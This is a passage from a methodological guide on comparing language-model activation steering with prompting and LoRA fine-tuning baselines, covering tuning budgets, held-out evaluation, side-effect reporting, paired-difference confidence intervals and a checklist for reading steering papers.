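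The AUSteer experiments include no prompting or fine-tuning baseline, although 1,000 questions with correct answers would be enough to train a LoRA adapter, and a few of them would fit in a prompt. The results can therefore show that AUSteer uses the pairs better than other steering methods, but not that steering is a better use of them than prompting or fine-tuning.

The judge's scores are also information that can be used for tuning. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, a fixed steering strength did much worse when they chose it without those scores. If researchers use the scores to choose the steering strength, they should also use them to choose the prompt and the learning rate.

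### Step 3: Fix a common tuning budget

Researchers should set the budget before they see any results, because otherwise they tend to keep tuning until their own method wins. "Equal budget" can mean at least four things:

- **Equal settings:** every method tries the same number of configurations.
- **Equal judged answers:** every method gets the same number of scored outputs for choosing among configurations.
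- **Equal compute:** every method gets the same processor time for training, generating and judging.
- **Equal human effort:** people spend the same number of hours on every method.

These definitions can give very different results. Suppose building a steering vector takes 5 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), training LoRA once takes 20 GPU-minutes, and generating and judging five answers takes half a GPU-minute. The first two figures are close to Panickssery and colleagues' timings.

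| What the researcher equalises | Steering | Prompting | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 settings each | 14 strengths in 12 GPU-minutes | 14 drafts in 7 GPU-minutes | 14 learning rates in 287 GPU-minutes |
| 60 GPU-minutes each | 110 strengths | 120 drafts | 2 learning rates |

LoRA uses 24 times as much compute as steering when both methods try the same number of settings, and with equal compute it can try only two settings to steering's 110. Counting judged answers gives a third result. In the top row, each method uses 70 judged answers, but a researcher could instead pick LoRA's learning rate by how well the trained model predicts a few example answers it hasn't seen. LoRA would then still try 14 settings but use no judged answers.

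Human tuning effort is the hardest resource to measure and probably the most unequal across methods. Researchers can reduce the gap by using an automatic tuner for every method, as Melis and colleagues did, or by asking someone who expects the baseline to win to tune it.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give a good example of equal settings in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. They propose a small trained module that changes the residual stream at every layer, and they compare it with LoRA, ReFT and full fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks. They try five learning rates for each method and choose among them using a validation set. For ReFT, they also try two choices of token position, so it gets more tuning than their own method.

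Five learning rates can still cover very different ranges. On the models with about a billion parameters, they span a 30-fold range for LoRA, a 20-fold range for full fine-tuning and only a sixfold range for the main steering method. A narrower grid has more closely spaced values, which helps only if the best value lies inside it. Adila and colleagues shifted each grid according to how many weights the method trains, which is sensible but depends on their judgement.

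No single definition of a fair comparison suits every study. Giving each method the same number of judged answers works well for comparing steering with prompting. Fine-tuning needs a minimum sweep regardless of the compute required, because trying only two learning rates reveals very little about what it can do. The researcher can report that compute separately. If a study claims that steering uses less compute, equal compute is the right rule. If the ranking changes with the definition, the paper should include both rankings.

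### A strong prompt and a strong fine-tuned model

A strong prompt baseline should go through the same kind of search as the steering strength. With AXBENCH's budget of 70 judged answers per concept, a researcher could do the following:

1. Ask a language model for 14 drafts that differ in length, forcefulness and position (system prompt or user message).
2. Add worked examples to about half of the drafts, taken from the examples that the steering method learns from.
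3. Score every draft on the selection instructions, with the same judge and the same overall score that select the steering strength.
4. Test only the winning draft on the held-out instructions.

Five instructions per draft are too few to identify the best draft reliably, as the earlier worked example showed. Choosing the template before the draft helps and takes little extra computation. If all 500 concepts share 14 templates, each template's average covers 2,500 answers, which is enough to tell a good template from a mediocre one. Scoring the drafts in two rounds also helps. Testing 14 drafts on two instructions each, then the best four on ten new ones each, takes 68 judged answers, most of them for the most promising drafts. In long conversations, the baseline should also repeat the instruction at later turns.

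A strong fine-tuning baseline uses the same examples as the steering method and tries at least five learning rates. If the best learning rate is the largest or smallest one tried, the researcher should extend the range, because a better value may lie outside it. For example, when Adila and colleagues tested the version of their own method that trains a single vector per layer on Gemma 3 1B, the largest learning rate they tried was best on three of the four tasks for which they report a best rate.

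The sweep should also cover LoRA's rank and the length of training. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Adila and colleagues report 84.7% for LoRA at rank 8 on Llama 3.2 1B and 86.2% for their own method. In a separate table, LoRA at rank 16 scores 88.4%. Whether their method beats LoRA therefore depends on the rank, which the learning-rate sweep doesn't vary.

They have a partial defence, because they claim high accuracy from very few trained weights, and LoRA at rank 16 trains about 20 times as many as their method. But they also say their method consistently outperforms LoRA, and it doesn't on Qwen 3 4B. Averaged over the six tasks on that model, LoRA scores 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and their method scores 0.9 points below it.

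Finally, the methods should share a training objective. If the steering method learns from pairs of good and bad answers, LoRA should too, as it did in the RePS experiments.

### Steps 4 and 5: Tune on a selection set, report on held-out data

Held-out examples remove selection bias only if no choice depends on their scores, including the choice of which version of a method to report as the main result.

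Feng and colleagues say that they ran the same sweep for every baseline as for AUSteer. AUSteer has two settings, the number of activations and the strength, and they varied each from 1 to 100. They don't say which data they used for the full sweep. When they repeated it on Llama 2 7B Chat with only 100 validation examples, AUSteer's average accuracy over five tasks fell from 61.3% to 61.0%. SADI, the best baseline, scored 59.5%. So even if the full sweep used the test questions, that probably accounts for only about 0.3 points of AUSteer's 1.9-point lead.

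A bigger problem is that nine of the 15 accuracy scores for the three rival methods on Llama 2 are copied from earlier papers, so Feng and colleagues' sweep can't have applied to them. Feng and colleagues also test two versions of AUSteer, which act on different parts of each layer. On Llama 2, the first version leads SADI by 1.9 points and the second by 0.15, but on Qwen3-8B the second version scores higher than the first. The paper rightly reports both, since reporting only the better version for each model would be tuning on the test set.

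### Step 6: Fix the concept list in advance and report all of it

Results vary so much across concepts that a researcher who chooses which ones to include after seeing the scores can get almost any average. The safest approach is to draw the concepts at random from a public list and publish the selection before running the experiments. The paper should report the score for every concept and the number of concepts on which the method did worse than the unsteered model.

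Yang and colleagues run the tests that need less compute on all 500 AXBENCH concepts and the more demanding ones on the same 50 concepts for every method. This is a reasonable way to save compute, because no method gets an easier list. The exception is full fine-tuning, which covers only 20 concepts. Their comparison across languages leaves out the methods that barely worked in English, so counts such as "11 of 13 methods" cover only the methods that did better there, although the appendix has the full results.

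Eshraghi and colleagues test two emotions, fear and sadness, although their emotion classifier covers six. To limit the number of judge calls, they use only one model per emotion, Gemma for fear and Llama for sadness, to test whether steering harms ordinary answers. They disclose this, but a reader would trust the pattern more if they had steered towards all six emotions or chosen two at random.

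### Step 7: Report what steering costs

A concept score means little unless the paper also reports how much steering worsens the model's other behavior at the same strength. Otherwise a method can look effective at a high strength and harmless at a low one, even if it is not both at any single strength.

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind. They measure 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on fluency, relevance, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, resistance to jailbreaks, social bias and truthfulness. They also run each adjustable method at many strengths and plot one curve per method of concept score against damage. To calculate damage, they put eleven kinds of loss on a common scale and average them.

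On both sizes of Gemma 2, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt without also having a larger average loss. All-layer PSR, which beats the prompt on AXBENCH's own score, raised the concept score on the larger model by 1.30 out of a possible 2, with an average loss of 0.12 on the common scale.

The average weights all losses equally, so a loss in mathematics counts as much as a loss in resistance to jailbreaks, though a user might care about only one of them. Yang and colleagues check other weightings in an appendix. A more serious limitation is that each prompt has one fixed wording, so prompting appears as a single point and steering as a curve. PSR reaches concept scores that the prompt never reaches, and nobody knows what losses a more forceful prompt would have caused at that level. Testing a series of increasingly insistent prompts would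 have produced a curve for prompting too.

Side effects can also be improvements. Some weak interventions raised scores on unrelated tests, and reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. A paper should report gains and losses separately, because an average can hide both.

Testing only on inputs like those a method learned from can also hide the side effects of steering. Yang and colleagues took methods that had learned each concept from one set of examples and tested them on prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives results for the smaller Gemma model on 50 concepts. Each figure is the change in score from the unsteered model in the same language, where scores range from 0 to 2.

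| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| All-layer PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

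HyperSteer raises concept scores as much in the other languages as in English, but it lowers relevance twice as much and fluency nearly three times as much. If only the concept were scored, HyperSteer would seem to work equally well in all the languages.

### Step 8: Publish the prompts, settings and scores

A paper should print every prompt word for word, the range of settings tried and the one chosen for each method, and the judge's instructions. Otherwise a reader can't tell a strong baseline from a weak one. Adila et al. and Feng et al. both release their code, but they print the chosen settings only for their own methods. So a reader can see that the learning rate chosen for the vector version was at the edge of its grid, but can't check whether LoRA's was too.

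Reporting a baseline's scores for individual concepts matters as much as reporting its settings, because a later team that copies only the average can't work out how certain a lead over that baseline is.

### How precise is the difference?

A published average depends on at least four choices: the concepts, the instructions, the random seed and the judge. Testing more concepts and instructions reduces the variation from the first two, but accounting for the others requires repeated runs with different seeds and a second judge.

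Adila and colleagues trained each method five times, except for full fine-tuning, which they ran once. On Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions with two options, LoRA's accuracy on Llama 3.2 1B had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Their method's average was 3.1 points higher than LoRA's, but the standard error of that gap is about 2.2 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Their main claim is that their method comes within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, but another full fine-tuning run could have moved that gap in either direction.

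Eshraghi and colleagues had two judges, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare steered answers with unsteered ones. One gate steers 20% of tokens, chosen by rising uncertainty about the next token. GPT-5 mini preferred this gate's steered answers 52.1% of the time, and Sonnet preferred them 56.7% of the time. This 4.6-point gap is larger than the 3.5-point spread among all six gates under Sonnet. Judging more answers wouldn't close the gap, because it reflects a difference in the judges' preferences.

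#### Paired differences

To compare steering with a prompt, the researcher should subtract the two scores concept by concept:

d = (steering score on a concept) − (prompt score on the same concept)

The average of these differences over n concepts has a 95% interval of about

average d ± 1.96 · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between concepts. Subtracting first helps because some concepts are hard for every method, and the shared difficulty cancels. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across concepts and the two sets have a correlation of 0.5, the differences also have a standard deviation of 0.5. Treating the two sets as unrelated would give 0.71, and an interval 41% wider.

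Adila and colleagues compared a linear adapter with LoRA on open-ended answers to 805 instructions. After an adjustment for length, the adapter beat GPT-4 Turbo on 11.0% of the instructions, and the best LoRA run beat it on 10.5%. They report a separate standard error of about 0.5 points for each, which suggests a tie. Because both models answered the same instructions, the paired differences could have given a more precise comparison.

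The papers with AXBENCH scores don't report s, so suppose it is 0.5 on AXBENCH's scale from 0 to 2.

| Number of concepts | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.112 | ±0.22 |
| 50 | 0.071 | ±0.14 |
| 500 | 0.022 | ±0.04 |

With 500 concepts, HyperSteer's leads of 0.011 and 0.016 over the prompt are well inside the interval, so they could be luck. PSR's lead of 0.045 on the larger Gemma model is right at the edge of the interval, and its lead of 0.140 on the smaller one is clear. CCS trailed the prompt by about 0.19 on 50 concepts, which is also a clear difference. With 20 concepts, which AXBENCH and Yang and colleagues both use for full fine-tuning, a researcher can't reliably detect a gap smaller than about 0.2, and most gaps that steering papers report are smaller than that.

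#### Resampling whole concepts

The formula uses the number of concepts rather than the number of answers because the five answers about a concept share one steering vector and one prompt, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Treating all 2,500 answers as independent results makes the interval too narrow.

Treating answers as independent causes the largest error when a study has few concepts and many answers for each. Suppose that the true gap between the methods varies across concepts with a standard deviation of 0.35, and that single answers vary around that gap with a standard deviation of 0.8. With five answers per concept, the per-concept differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the table. With 20 concepts and 50 answers each, treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives an interval of ±0.05, but the correct interval is ±0.16, about three times as wide. Extra answers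 reduce the noise within each concept but not the uncertainty from having only 20 concepts.

A simple way to get this right is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data:

1. Calculate the paired difference for every concept, averaged over its instructions.
2. Draw as many concepts as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
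3. Average the differences in the new sample.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The bootstrap doesn't assume a normal distribution, which is useful because many AXBENCH scores are 0. Its intervals tend to be slightly too narrow when there are only 20 or so concepts. If every concept uses the same five instructions, the researcher should resample the instructions too, so that the interval reflects the variation that comes from the choice of instructions. The interval reflects variation between training runs only if the study includes several runs with different seeds.

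### A checklist for reading a steering paper

1. Do the researchers include the baseline that their claim needs, such as a prompt if they say that steering beats prompting?
2. Did every method have access to the same examples and the same judge?
3. How many settings and judged answers did each method get, and did the researchers run the baselines themselves or copy the scores?
4. Did they choose the prompt from several drafts, including some with worked examples?
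5. Did they sweep the learning rate for fine-tuning, and does the best value lie inside the range?
6. Do the reported scores come from examples that played no part in any choice?
7. Did they fix the list of concepts in advance, and do they report all of it?
8. Do they report fluency, relevance and general ability at the same strength as the headline result?
9. Is the lead larger than its 95% interval, calculated over concepts?
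10. Do they publish the prompts, winning settings and concept scores for the baselines as well as for their own method?
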